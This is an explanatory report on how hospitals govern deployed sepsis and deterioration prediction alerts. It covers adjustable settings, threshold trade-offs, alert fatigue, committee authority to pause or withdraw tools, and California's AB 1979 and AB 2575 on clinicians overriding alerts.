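# Who may adjust or disable alerts from deployed clinical prediction tools, and on what evidence

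## What can be adjusted or switched off in a clinical prediction alert?

A clinical prediction alert is a message that hospital software sends to staff when a patient's records suggest a raised risk of some condition. The software contains a prediction model, which turns data such as age, pulse and blood results into a risk score. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) found that most published accounts of such models in daily use concern sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Other models score the risk of sudden deterioration on a ward or of readmission after discharge.

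A hospital that installs a sepsis prediction model must choose the score that triggers an alert, the staff who receive it and the patients to exclude, and it can revise each choice later. Many hospitals in the United States get their model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. Epic released a first version in 2018 and a revised one in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original, according to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

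### From the patient's record to a response

*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail the sepsis alert that Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, built around Epic's model. Suppose a 70-year-old man with a chest infection is on an ordinary ward there. Nurses enter his temperature and pulse, the laboratory returns his blood results, and the model computes a score from them. Epic's revised model recalculates the score every 15 minutes. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises with risk, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is not a percentage chance of sepsis.

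Ochsner sorts the scores into low, medium, high and very high risk, and only high and very high scores trigger an alert that interrupts the user. The threshold, the lowest score that triggers this alert, is therefore where the high band begins.

If the man's score crosses that line, his doctor and nurse get different messages. When the doctor enters an order or a note, a message appears that the patient is at high risk, with a button to start the hospital's sepsis protocol and a timer. The nurse sees the abnormal readings and three questions: whether the symptoms suggest infection, whether at least two listed signs are present, and whether an organ is failing for some reason other than a chronic illness. If all three answers are yes, the nurse can order a lactate test, check vital signs more often and start the timer, which the whole team can see.

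A score can cross the threshold without anyone seeing a message. At Harris Health in Houston, the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Other hospitals put scores on a dashboard or a ranked worklist, or page a team.

Even a correct alert does not always add anything. Over six months in 2022, Ochsner's nurses answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients. They started the protocol for 39, and another 182 were already receiving appropriate treatment.

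### The changes a hospital can make

Staff who speak of "switching off" an alert may mean anything from one click at one bedside to the end of the tool.

| Change | Patients it affects | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Override one alert | One patient, on one occasion | A change of mind, though the delay remains |
| Suppress alerts for one patient | One patient, for hours or a whole stay | Often nothing, because the suppression expires |
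| Change who receives alerts | Every alerted patient on the units concerned | A new setting, then new habits and training |
| Move the threshold | Every patient who scores between the old value and the new | A new setting |
| Pause alerts while the model runs silently | Every patient in the unit or hospital | A decision to restart, with stored scores to support it |
| Recalibrate or retrain the model | Every patient with a score | The old version, if the hospital kept it, and a fresh check of the threshold |
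| Withdraw the tool | Every present and future patient | Something close to a new introduction |

A single click often both overrides an alert and suppresses later ones. At Ochsner, a doctor who declines the sepsis alert picks a reason. If the reason is that the patient does not have sepsis or is already receiving adequate treatment, the software withholds the alert for that patient for 24 hours. If the patient is on comfort measures (care aimed at relief rather than cure), the software withholds it for the rest of the stay. If the doctor was only reviewing the chart, the alert stops for that doctor alone. A doctor who picks either of the first two reasons may not have in mind that this also hides the alert from colleagues until the next day.

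Ochsner also built standing exclusions into the software, so no alert goes out for patients who are already on antibiotics, in intensive care, in inpatient hospice care, or in the emergency department but not admitted. Because no clinician weighs the individual case, these exclusions are similar in reach to a change of threshold.

The harm from suppressing alerts depends on how long the suppression lasts. Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, ran Epic's revised model without showing staff the scores, and Tuttle and colleagues used the data to simulate an eight-hour mute after every alert. With the mute, the scores' ability to separate patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They attribute the drop to patients who set off an early false alarm on the way to sepsis, because the mute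 then hides the later alert that would have mattered. The study is a preprint. It also probably overstates the harm of a considered suppression, because its simulation muted alerts automatically, whereas at Ochsner a clinician responds first.

Wong and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour mute at four health systems and found far fewer alerts, but the share of true ones was still low. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, report that Duke University Hospital removed a similar option from Sepsis Watch, its own sepsis model and display. The first version had a 12-hour "snooze" that took a patient off the screen. The second version dropped it and kept all patients visible.

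A hospital can change who receives an alert without changing the scores, and this can determine whether anyone acts on it. Because an earlier warning system had tired out frontline staff, Duke sent Sepsis Watch alerts to rapid response nurses, who call the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. At first these nurses also called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on, but Duke soon had them call the bedside nurse directly.

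The University of California San Diego chose bedside nurses to receive alerts from its sepsis model, COMPOSER, because nurses open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, counted 235 alerts a month there, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without responding. If the same alerts went to a handful of doctors, each doctor would receive many more.

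The alert threshold is easy to change, but the change has a wide effect, and a value that works in one hospital may not work in another. Wong and colleagues found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of their four health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own past patients. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and the reverse swap would have produced many more alerts at Emory.

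A hospital can pause alerts and decide later whether to restart them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* records that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The model can keep running silently during a pause, computing and storing scores that the treating staff do not see, so the hospital can later compare them with patient outcomes. Duke ran its model this way for three months before launch. If the hospital stops the model too, it is harder to reconstruct what the model would have flagged.

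Recalibration and retraining change the score. Recalibration adjusts the outputs so that predicted risks match observed rates. If it only stretches or shrinks the scale, patients keep the same risk ranking, and the effect on alerts is the same as changing the alert threshold. Retraining fits the model to newer data and can change the ranking, so some patients who would have triggered an alert before no longer do.

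Alerts are usually adjusted or switched off because of dataset shift, a change in patients, care or records that makes a model's past performance a poor guide to its present performance. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers took a model built on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period. Some apparent shift comes from technical errors, which retraining is the wrong way to fix. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* distinguishes updating a model from correcting such an error, for example one that appears when the record system adopts a revised data standard.

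Withdrawal is a lasting decision to stop using an alert or its model. An alert can be withdrawn while its model keeps running. When the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues moved to Epic's revised model, they stopped alerting on the old one but continued to run it silently. This let the researchers compare the two versions, and the new one did better at every site.

### One ward, two thresholds

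Four terms describe how an alert performs. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who neither had the condition nor developed it within the stated period. A missed case is a patient with the condition for whom the tool gave no alert or gave one too late to matter. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool gave an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who had the condition.

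In a hypothetical ward, 50 of 1,000 admitted patients deteriorate. The hospital is choosing between a high and a low alert threshold for the same model, and every alert for a patient who deteriorates comes in time.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients | 100 | 300 |
| True cases among them | 25 | 40 |
| False alarms | 75 | 260 |
| Missed cases | 25 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
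| Positive predictive value | 25 ÷ 100 = 25% | 40 ÷ 300 = 13% |

The low threshold finds 15 more patients but produces 185 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra patient found. The hospital can't judge from the table alone whether that is worthwhile. Twelve false alarms per extra patient seem acceptable if a nurse takes a two-minute look at each, but may not if each leads to a course of antibiotics and a call to the intensive care team. The decision also depends on how many of the 15 patients the staff would have noticed anyway, and whether the ward has enough people to answer 300 alerts. Duke set its threshold partly by asking what one nurse could handle, and settled on up to four high-risk alerts an hour. A measure called net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale, but someone must first judge how much harm a false alert does.

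Some hospitals accept missing more cases so that alerts tire their staff less. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports a target of 80% sensitivity in an emergency department, but the cutoff chosen to avoid tiring clinicians with alerts gave 76%.

Positive predictive values are low partly because few patients deteriorate. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate, and that the high threshold still catches half of them with the same rate of false alarms among the rest. It then produces 10 true alerts and roughly 77 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops from 25% to about 11% although the model is no worse. At the 60% setting in the four health systems, the value ranged from 13% to 26%. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported a value of 12% for Epic's first version at Michigan.

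### Alert fatigue

The table is also based on the assumption that staff respond to the three-hundredth alert as they did to the first. When they don't, this is called alert fatigue, and researchers disagree about what it consists of. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a definition in which clinicians see the same type of alert repeatedly over time and grow numb to it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call this desensitisation and contrast it with a competing explanation, overload, in which people receive more messages than they can sort into useful and useless.

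A study of the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York tested whether clinicians ignore reminders because they are overloaded or because they grow used to them. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by a further 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time. These results favour overload and suggest that cutting repeats and useless alerts will do more than redesigning an old alert to look new. However, the study covered reminders about vaccines and blood tests, and clinicians may respond differently to sepsis alerts.

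A high override rate does not prove fatigue. Earlier studies cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and many of those overrides were justified. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* states that an override is not "a direct synonym for fatigue, inattention, or unsafe care". The alert may have been a duplicate, or the doctor may have known something that was not in the record. Fatigue is harder to doubt in some cases. An early warning score at two Duke hospitals produced 175,357 alerts in a year, more than 100 a day for some patients, and Amusa and colleagues report that nurses ignored 86% of them.

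### The errors that staff do not see

Staff see false alarms on every shift, and each one takes time. A missed case triggers no alert, and even if staff notice the patient deteriorating, nothing on the screen links it to a score just below the threshold. Complaints about an alert will therefore mostly concern false alarms. The easiest response is to raise the threshold, but this increases the number of missed cases, which nobody reports.

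Hospitals' own monitoring can leave out the cases an alert missed. The weekly Sepsis Watch reports that Sendak and colleagues list covered the number of patients on the screen and how promptly staff treated them, but not how many patients developed sepsis without a prior high-risk flag.

Finding patients whom an alert missed takes a deliberate search. At Harris Health, Ostermayer and colleagues reviewed 145,885 emergency visits from 2023 and recalculated a score for organ failure at 15-minute intervals. They found 5,433 visits with sepsis, and in 3,180 of them the alert had never appeared. Their count leaves out patients whom the model missed and no doctor treated for sepsis, because they identified sepsis partly by orders for blood cultures and antibiotics.

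## Who in a hospital may change or stop an alert?

The closest thing to a national rule in the United States covers alarms on medical devices and comes from the Joint Commission, a private organisation that inspects and accredits hospitals. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require a hospital to identify its most important alarm signals and write a policy for managing them. The policy must specify who has the authority to set an alarm's parameters, change them and set them to "off". It must also cover when staff may disable an alarm and which settings are clinically appropriate.

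For a heart monitor, such a policy might let a nurse lower the heart rate limit for one patient whose pulse is always slow, but require a doctor's order to turn the alarm off and a department head's approval to change the default for the ward. The Joint Commission requires each hospital to put in writing who may make these changes, but lets the hospital decide who they are.

### Device alarms and software alerts

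The rule began as a patient safety goal, and the Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013) explains why. On some units, alarms could sound several hundred times per patient per day, and overwhelmed staff might turn them down, switch them off or move their settings outside safe limits. The organisation's database held 98 reports of alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, and a patient died in 80 of them. Hospitals report voluntarily, so these counts don't measure how common such events were.

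The Joint Commission also ran a survey in March 2012, which drew almost 1,600 responses. Seventy percent of respondents believed alarms were effectively managed, but fewer than half had an organisation-wide process for this. Hospitals then had until January 2016 to write their policies.

The 2013 document applies the goal to equipment such as heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators. It generally excludes alerts from computerised order entry and other information technology systems, so the original goal did not cover a sepsis alert in a patient's electronic record.

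The 2026 text repeats the list of policy topics word for word but has no note about which systems it covers. The coverage probably has not changed, because the 2013 exclusion was in the explanation, not in the requirement itself. A hospital may add its sepsis alert to its list of important alarms, and most of the policy questions would apply to it unchanged.

Two other requirements in the 2026 goals affect prediction alerts indirectly. A hospital must have written criteria for the early warning signs of deterioration and for how staff should respond. If those criteria include a model's score, anyone who changes the alert threshold also changes a documented clinical policy, and the people who approved that policy can reasonably expect a say. Hospital leaders must also let staff report system failures internally without risk of retaliation. This protects a nurse who complains about an alert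 but doesn't authorize the nurse to turn it off.

### Guidance and certification for AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops good practice with health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance covers tools that predict and tools that generate text, so it applies to sepsis models. It recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure, appoint someone with technical expertise to lead the use of AI, and keep the governing board informed. It also recommends that they name the people who monitor their tools, check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and have a process for reporting ongoing errors to leadership and vendors.

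The guidance does not ask hospitals to name who may pause or stop a tool. A hospital could follow all of it and still have nobody with clear authority to turn off a faulty alert at the weekend.

A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the Joint Commission certifies the organisation, not individual products. The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Ken Grubbs, the Joint Commission's head of accreditation and certification, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need some type of registry of the products they use, a way to track changes to them, and the monitoring that any quality programme would include. Neither account mentions a requirement to decide who may stop a tool.

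The omission may be a side effect of the organisation's decision not to prescribe who should sit on a governance body. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, said in the same interview that it had considered doing so but dropped the idea because small hospitals, in some of which the chief operating officer also does maintenance work, could not comply.

That is a good reason not to require a committee of seven specialists, but a weak reason to leave out the power to stop a tool. The alarm rule already avoids the problem by letting each hospital write down its own answer, so a hospital where one person does three jobs can name that person.

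CHAI has published more detailed playbooks to go with the certification. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, they cover eight subjects, including managing a tool over its whole life, and each hospital is expected to interpret them for its own circumstances. Authority over a particular alert therefore still depends mostly on the hospital's own written policies.

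### What hospitals have written for themselves

Many large health systems have a governance committee that approves and reviews prediction tools. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* is one of the more precise published accounts of how such a committee works. The committee meets monthly for 90 minutes. A vote requires representatives from at least six of the nine voting units, and every voting member present must agree before the committee endorses a tool. The core members include people from nursing, pathology, radiology, ethics and information technology.

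A new request goes first to the committee's co-chairs. They meet the person who wants the tool, check that nothing similar already exists, and find out whether the necessary data is available and reliable. The committee then decides whether the model should be built and run silently. After six months of silent running, it decides whether the model is fit for clinical use. It can also approve running several similar models silently at the same time to compare them.

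The charter allows the committee only to endorse a tool or defer it. It has no procedure for withdrawing an endorsement, pausing an alert or changing a threshold after launch. In the hypothetical ward described earlier, the low threshold produced three times as many alerts as the high one. Under the charter, a team could get a tool endorsed at the high threshold and later switch to the low one without another vote.

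The committee's unanimity rule lets one doubtful member block a new tool. The rule would also work badly if the committee applied it to withdrawals, because one member could keep an alert running against the wishes of everyone else. The University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020 shows that a hospital sometimes needs to act between monthly meetings. The charter does allow extra meetings, and it lists an "incident" route for requests to the IT department, which staff may in practice use to get an alert turned off.

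The Analytics Oversight Committee at UC Davis Health in California has used its power to stop a tool. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2022) reports that the committee had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, some on condition of a successful pilot. The committee declined to advance one model because the people affected did not agree on it, and decommissioned another because of questions about whether its inputs were fair. The published framework lists questions to ask before a model goes into use, such as whether it is accurate enough for the risk involved, but does not specify who can ask for a model's removal or what vote that would take.

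UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, has the closest thing to a published process for stopping a tool. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a central committee that sets up a sub-committee for each tool. The sub-committee checks the model on UW Health's own patients before launch and keeps meeting on a fixed schedule afterwards. Its monitoring must include criteria for re-evaluation, and the process ends with either updating the model or removing it if it is "no longer needed or functioning correctly".

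By 2022 UW Health had deployed tools ten times and retired two. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" to mean withdrawing a tool that worked but was no longer needed, as distinct from removing one because of errors or poor performance. One retired model predicted days when an emergency department would be unusually busy, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing and no longer needed the prediction. Retiring a tool like this is easy because nobody is worse off without it. The reported results include no case in which the committee removed a live tool for performing badly, so they don't show how it would handle that harder decision.

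Duke Health in North Carolina has focused its rules more on tracking tools and naming the people responsible for them. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* requires registration of any electronic algorithm that may affect care. This includes formulas that clinicians agreed on from experience, such as a simple early warning score, as well as machine learning models. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight* programme then evaluates tools at checkpoints from development or purchase through to monitoring.

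At Duke, an alert's two owners have the main role in changing it once it is in use. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that every AI tool there has a designated clinical owner and model owner. When a staff member files a safety report and marks it as involving AI, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team investigate it with the two owners. The owners then carry out any fix that comes out of the review, and serious events are referred to the leaders of AI governance.

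Joyce and colleagues also recommend that before a tool goes live, every health system should plan how to pause or disable it and what staff would do instead. They want the plan to name who is accountable for final safety decisions, but leave that choice to each health system. They observe that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking in practice.

Bryan Health, another system they describe, had a more developed process for approving tools than for overseeing them. It has five specialist groups, each with a 12-question assessment for proposed tools, but it was still working out its criteria for oversight after launch.

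### Who may move a threshold

Hospitals publish even less about who may change a threshold than about who may withdraw a tool. The clearest example, from the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, involves a simpler kind of alert. Patients there answered questionnaires at home after treatment, and the software alerted their care team if an answer crossed a threshold, such as severe pain. According to *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* (Strachna, Asan and Stetson, 2022), a work group for each questionnaire chose the first thresholds and adjusted them as needed. A committee of clinicians, researchers, statisticians and administrators met monthly, oversaw the programme and approved significant changes to its features.

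Between September 2016 and January 2021, patients submitted 470,841 questionnaires that could trigger an alert, and about 8% did. Staff documented 57% of the most severe alerts in the patient's record, compared with 28% of alerts with no severity label. Strachna and colleagues take this difference as a sign that clinicians agreed with the thresholds, but the evidence is weak. Staff may have documented severe alerts more often only because the screen showed them in red, and the figures do not show how many sick patients fell below the thresholds.

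The arrangement may also be harder to copy for a prediction model. A nurse who knows cancer patients can judge whether "moderate" pain should trigger a call, but has no direct way to judge whether a sepsis score of 30 should, because what that score means depends on the model and on the hospital's patients. A work group for a sepsis alert would need someone who can show which past patients each threshold would have flagged.

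### What each person can see and how fast they can act

People in different jobs see different parts of an alert's performance, and those who notice a problem first often have the least authority to fix it. The speeds in this table are rough estimates that assume the hospital has authorized each person to act.

| Role | What they see well | What they tend to miss | How fast they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
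| Bedside staff | Whether an alert fits the patient in front of them | Sick patients for whom no alert came | Minutes, for one patient |
| Unit lead | Alerts per shift and staff available to answer them | Performance on other units | Hours to days |
| Model owner | Scores, alert counts and technical faults | Whether the response helped the patient | Hours |
| Governance committee | Results across units and groups of patients | The daily work of a ward | Weeks, if it meets monthly |
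| Executives | Budget, staffing and legal risk across the hospital | How the model behaves in detail | Hours in a crisis, otherwise weeks |

Bedside staff can override an alert for one patient, but their influence over the alert as a whole is usually indirect. That influence can still be strong, as when Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Complaints only work if they reach someone who can act on them. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside each output so that staff can flag a strange result without filing a full safety report. Duke has a separate place to record problems that are not safety events, such as an alert that doesn't fit how a ward works.

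*Accelerating health system innovation* explains that Duke also invited users of Sepsis Watch to help design its evaluation, so that frontline clinicians would trust any later decision to keep or end the tool. A committee of administrators, doctors and nursing leaders monitored how well the programme worked.

Unit leads know whether a ward has enough staff to answer its alerts, but a committee may not find out until months later. The Michigan, UC Davis and UW Health documents don't give unit leads authority over alerts on their own, so those who want fewer alerts have to persuade someone else.

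The model owner, the named person responsible for a tool's performance and upkeep, is often best placed to catch a technical fault. If an update to the record system stops blood results from reaching the model, the owner can see the scores change before anyone on a ward notices that the alerts have stopped. But the owner may also be the tool's developer or main supporter, and so may be slow to accept that it isn't working. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate governance team oversee the people who run the tool, with as little overlap in membership as possible. They also say a hospital needs its own technology owner even for a tool it buys from a vendor, and must reassign the role when that person leaves.

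A committee can examine things that ward staff don't see. For example, the concern about the model that UC Davis decommissioned was about its inputs, which ward staff have little reason to inspect.

Executives sometimes make the final decision, whatever the committee recommends. For *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox worked with six American health systems and interviewed others. They found no standard rule for who decides whether to implement or decommission a tool. Some systems left the decision to the person who paid for the tool out of their budget, some to the review team or a larger governance group, and some to senior executives, who relied on the reviewers' recommendations. Where the committee only advises, leaders can go ahead with a tool it recommended against and ask it to help reduce the risks.

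A weakness of letting the budget holder decide whether to stop an alert is that the person who chose and paid for the tool would have to admit it was a mistake. Budget holders do have a reason to stop paying for something useless, but if an alert costs little to run, the nurses' time it wastes may never show up in their accounts.

### Central and local control

Parker and colleagues found that smaller health systems, and those with less AI expertise, generally assessed tools centrally. In some very large systems, a central team reviewed each tool and made detailed recommendations, but individual sites made the final decision. Other very large systems reviewed legal and privacy issues centrally and left sites to assess performance and clinical fit.

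One argument for central control is that a hospital can't oversee an alert it doesn't know about. Liao and colleagues admit that their committee may be unaware of AI that is built into a larger product and not sold as an algorithm. Central control also makes better use of scarce statistical skills and keeps the rules the same when patients move between wards. Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 30 on one ward and 50 on another. A patient with an unchanged score of 40 would trigger an alert on the first ward but not after a transfer to the second.

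One argument for local control is that hospitals may need different thresholds. Thresholds varied widely across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, so a single value for a large hospital group could flood one site with alerts and miss many patients at another. Local staff can also respond to a problem without waiting for a monthly meeting. AMIA, the American professional association for medical informatics, wants people with relevant expertise to influence both clinical use and governance, which is hard to achieve if every decision is made far from the ward.

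UW Health has tried both. It began with a separate work group for each tool, and these groups were quick and knew their subject. As the number of tools grew, nobody had an overview of them all, and the groups governed them inconsistently. UW Health then added the central committee but kept the groups as its sub-committees. Memorial Sloan Kettering divided the work similarly. Both institutions gave the detailed work to a group for each tool rather than to each ward, which avoids the problem of the transferred patient while keeping clinicians involved.

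This is the most promising arrangement in the published accounts, but the evidence for it is limited. Most of the people who describe these systems helped build them, and none compared missed cases or patient outcomes under central and local control.

Central review matters more when a ward wants to raise its alert threshold than when it wants to lower it. Raising the threshold gives staff immediate relief, but the patients missed as a result are hard to detect. Staff notice the extra alerts from a lower threshold straight away, though these may also put more demand on a rapid response team that other wards share.

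At the least, someone outside the ward should be able to find out that the change happened. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that hospitals keep a version and change log for each tool, name a clinical owner, and decide in advance what will trigger a reassessment. The suggested triggers include a heavier burden of false alarms and clinically important missed cases. If the log also records threshold changes, a reviewer can check whether missed cases rose after a ward raised its threshold, even if whoever made the change has left.

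## When may a clinician act against an alert, and what protects that choice?

A governance committee decides how an alert behaves for all patients, but a doctor or nurse still decides how to treat each one. In the United States, the legal test for that decision is the standard of care, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) defines for doctors as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful doctors ordinarily use in similar circumstances. An alert is one piece of evidence under that standard, so dismissing it isn't necessarily careless, and a high score alone doesn't justify giving antibiotics to a patient without an infection.

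Clinicians could therefore override alerts before any law mentioned AI. The California Hospital Association told legislators that licensed staff "retain full decision-making authority at all times". Nurses' unions doubt that this authority is of much use if a nurse can lose her job for using it. This disagreement led to two California bills in 2026, of which the governor signed one and vetoed the other.

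### What a clinician needs in order to disagree

Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for a man who has just returned from surgery. His pulse and temperature are up, but his nurse has seen many patients look like this after the same operation and thinks the alert is wrong. Even if she is free to say so, she may find it hard.

The nurse needs time and information to act against the alert. If she has several other patients, drawing blood for a lactate test may be quicker than examining the man properly and explaining why he doesn't need one. She also can't tell from a score of 40 which readings pushed it up, or how often an alert at that level is right. Most sepsis alerts at the thresholds discussed earlier are false alarms, and a nurse who doesn't know this may assume that each one is probably correct.

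The hospital's protocol may also keep a nurse from acting against an alert. If it requires a lactate test within an hour of every high score, skipping the test would break the protocol. She can examine the patient and call the doctor, but she usually can't cancel a test the doctor has ordered, so her disagreement can affect whether the test is done only if she reaches the doctor.

Discipline is also a risk, mostly for overriding alerts, so a nurse who wants to protect herself will follow alerts that she believes are wrong. If she follows a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary blood test and nobody is likely to ask why. But if she overrides an alert and the patient turns out to have sepsis, the record shows that the software warned her.

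California's two bills each dealt with part of this, but neither addressed time. AB 1979 concerns the freedom to use professional judgment, and AB 2575 concerned the risk of discipline. Earlier drafts of AB 2575 would also have given staff more information about the tools they use.

| | AB 1979 | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signed, in force from January 1, 2027 | Vetoed |
| Main rule | Hospitals must take reasonable steps so that licensed staff can use their own judgment | Employers could not have punished staff solely for overriding or relying on a system's output |
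| Enforcement | Professional licensing boards, in limited circumstances | The state Labor Commissioner |
| Lawsuits over harm | No new rule | Would have barred one defence that blames staff for not overriding |

### What AB 1979 requires

GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the law's final text. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The law defines such a system as an AI system whose predictions, recommendations or other analysis aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A machine learning model that alerts staff to sepsis fits this definition.

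California's legal guarantee of independent judgment may not cover simpler scores. The July 2 version that the Medical Board of California analysed covered any "automated decision system", including scores derived from statistical modelling or data analytics. The final definition covers only AI systems, and California defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A hospital could argue that an early warning score doesn't meet this definition because it only adds up points for pulse and breathing rate. A nurse could then have the guarantee for one alert but not for another that looks identical on her screen. Duke's registration rule avoids this gap by covering both kinds of score.

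AB 1979 also bars hospitals from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed staff, or to direct unlicensed staff to perform one. For example, a hospital may use a deterioration model to alert a nurse, but not to direct an unlicensed assistant to carry out an assessment that only a nurse may do.

The main duty became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. In May the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described a version that required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output and that licensed staff exercised independent judgment. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that the legislature replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", added the phrase "reasonable steps", and removed the ban on decisions that rest solely on an output.

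These changes matter for a hospital that sends a sepsis alert and expects staff to start treatment. Under the earlier wording, the hospital would have had to show that somebody had thought about the case. Under the final wording, it can argue that a nurse who could have declined the alert was still able to use her own judgment, even if she accepted every alert without looking at the patient. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a hospital can't know what a nurse was thinking when she clicked a button. But the law doesn't define "reasonable steps", and a hospital could claim that a "decline" button is enough.

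Summaries of the law tend to make it sound stronger than it is. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that a doctor or nurse would have the final say in a patient's care. Holland & Knight's legal alert *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment. Neither description matches the final text, which protects a provider's ability to exercise that judgment and doesn't settle which prevails when a nurse's judgment, a doctor's judgment and a written protocol conflict.

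The softer wording helped reduce opposition. The California Hospital Association had warned that an earlier draft would disrupt predictive alerts already built into record systems. Its *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the bill as amended. The Medical Board of California listed Epic, which supplies the sepsis model discussed earlier, among the opponents of the July version, but cautioned that its list might be out of date.

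Enforcement is limited too. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by doctors. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the relevant board can seek an injunction or restraining order. The new section sets no fine for a hospital that ignores its duty, though licensing boards and enforcement agencies keep any other remedies they already have. The section also gives nurses no specific way to complain if an employer punishes them for an override. A hospital that disciplined every nurse who declined an alert could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgment, but a nurse would need someone able and willing to act on that argument.

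### The protection against retaliation

AB 2575 would have given her a direct way to challenge retaliation. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an employer could not have retaliated or discriminated against a worker who used professional judgment in direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on, the output", such as an alert. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or sued the employer.

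Supporters of AB 2575 argued that a right to disagree is of little use to someone who fears the consequences. National Nurses United, a nurses' union that campaigned for the bill, said it affirmed the right to override unsafe outputs without fear of retaliation. The union's affiliate, the California Nurses Association, sponsored AB 1979, and KALW reported that the association's members picketed Kaiser Permanente hospitals over AI the same week the bills awaited the governor's decision.

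A coalition of hospitals, doctors' groups and health plans opposed the bill in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026). It argued that the bill would let staff override a system "without review or supervision", which could harm patients. It also argued that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's care. For example, a nurse might repeatedly dismiss correct alerts, and the hospital might do nothing for fear of a complaint.

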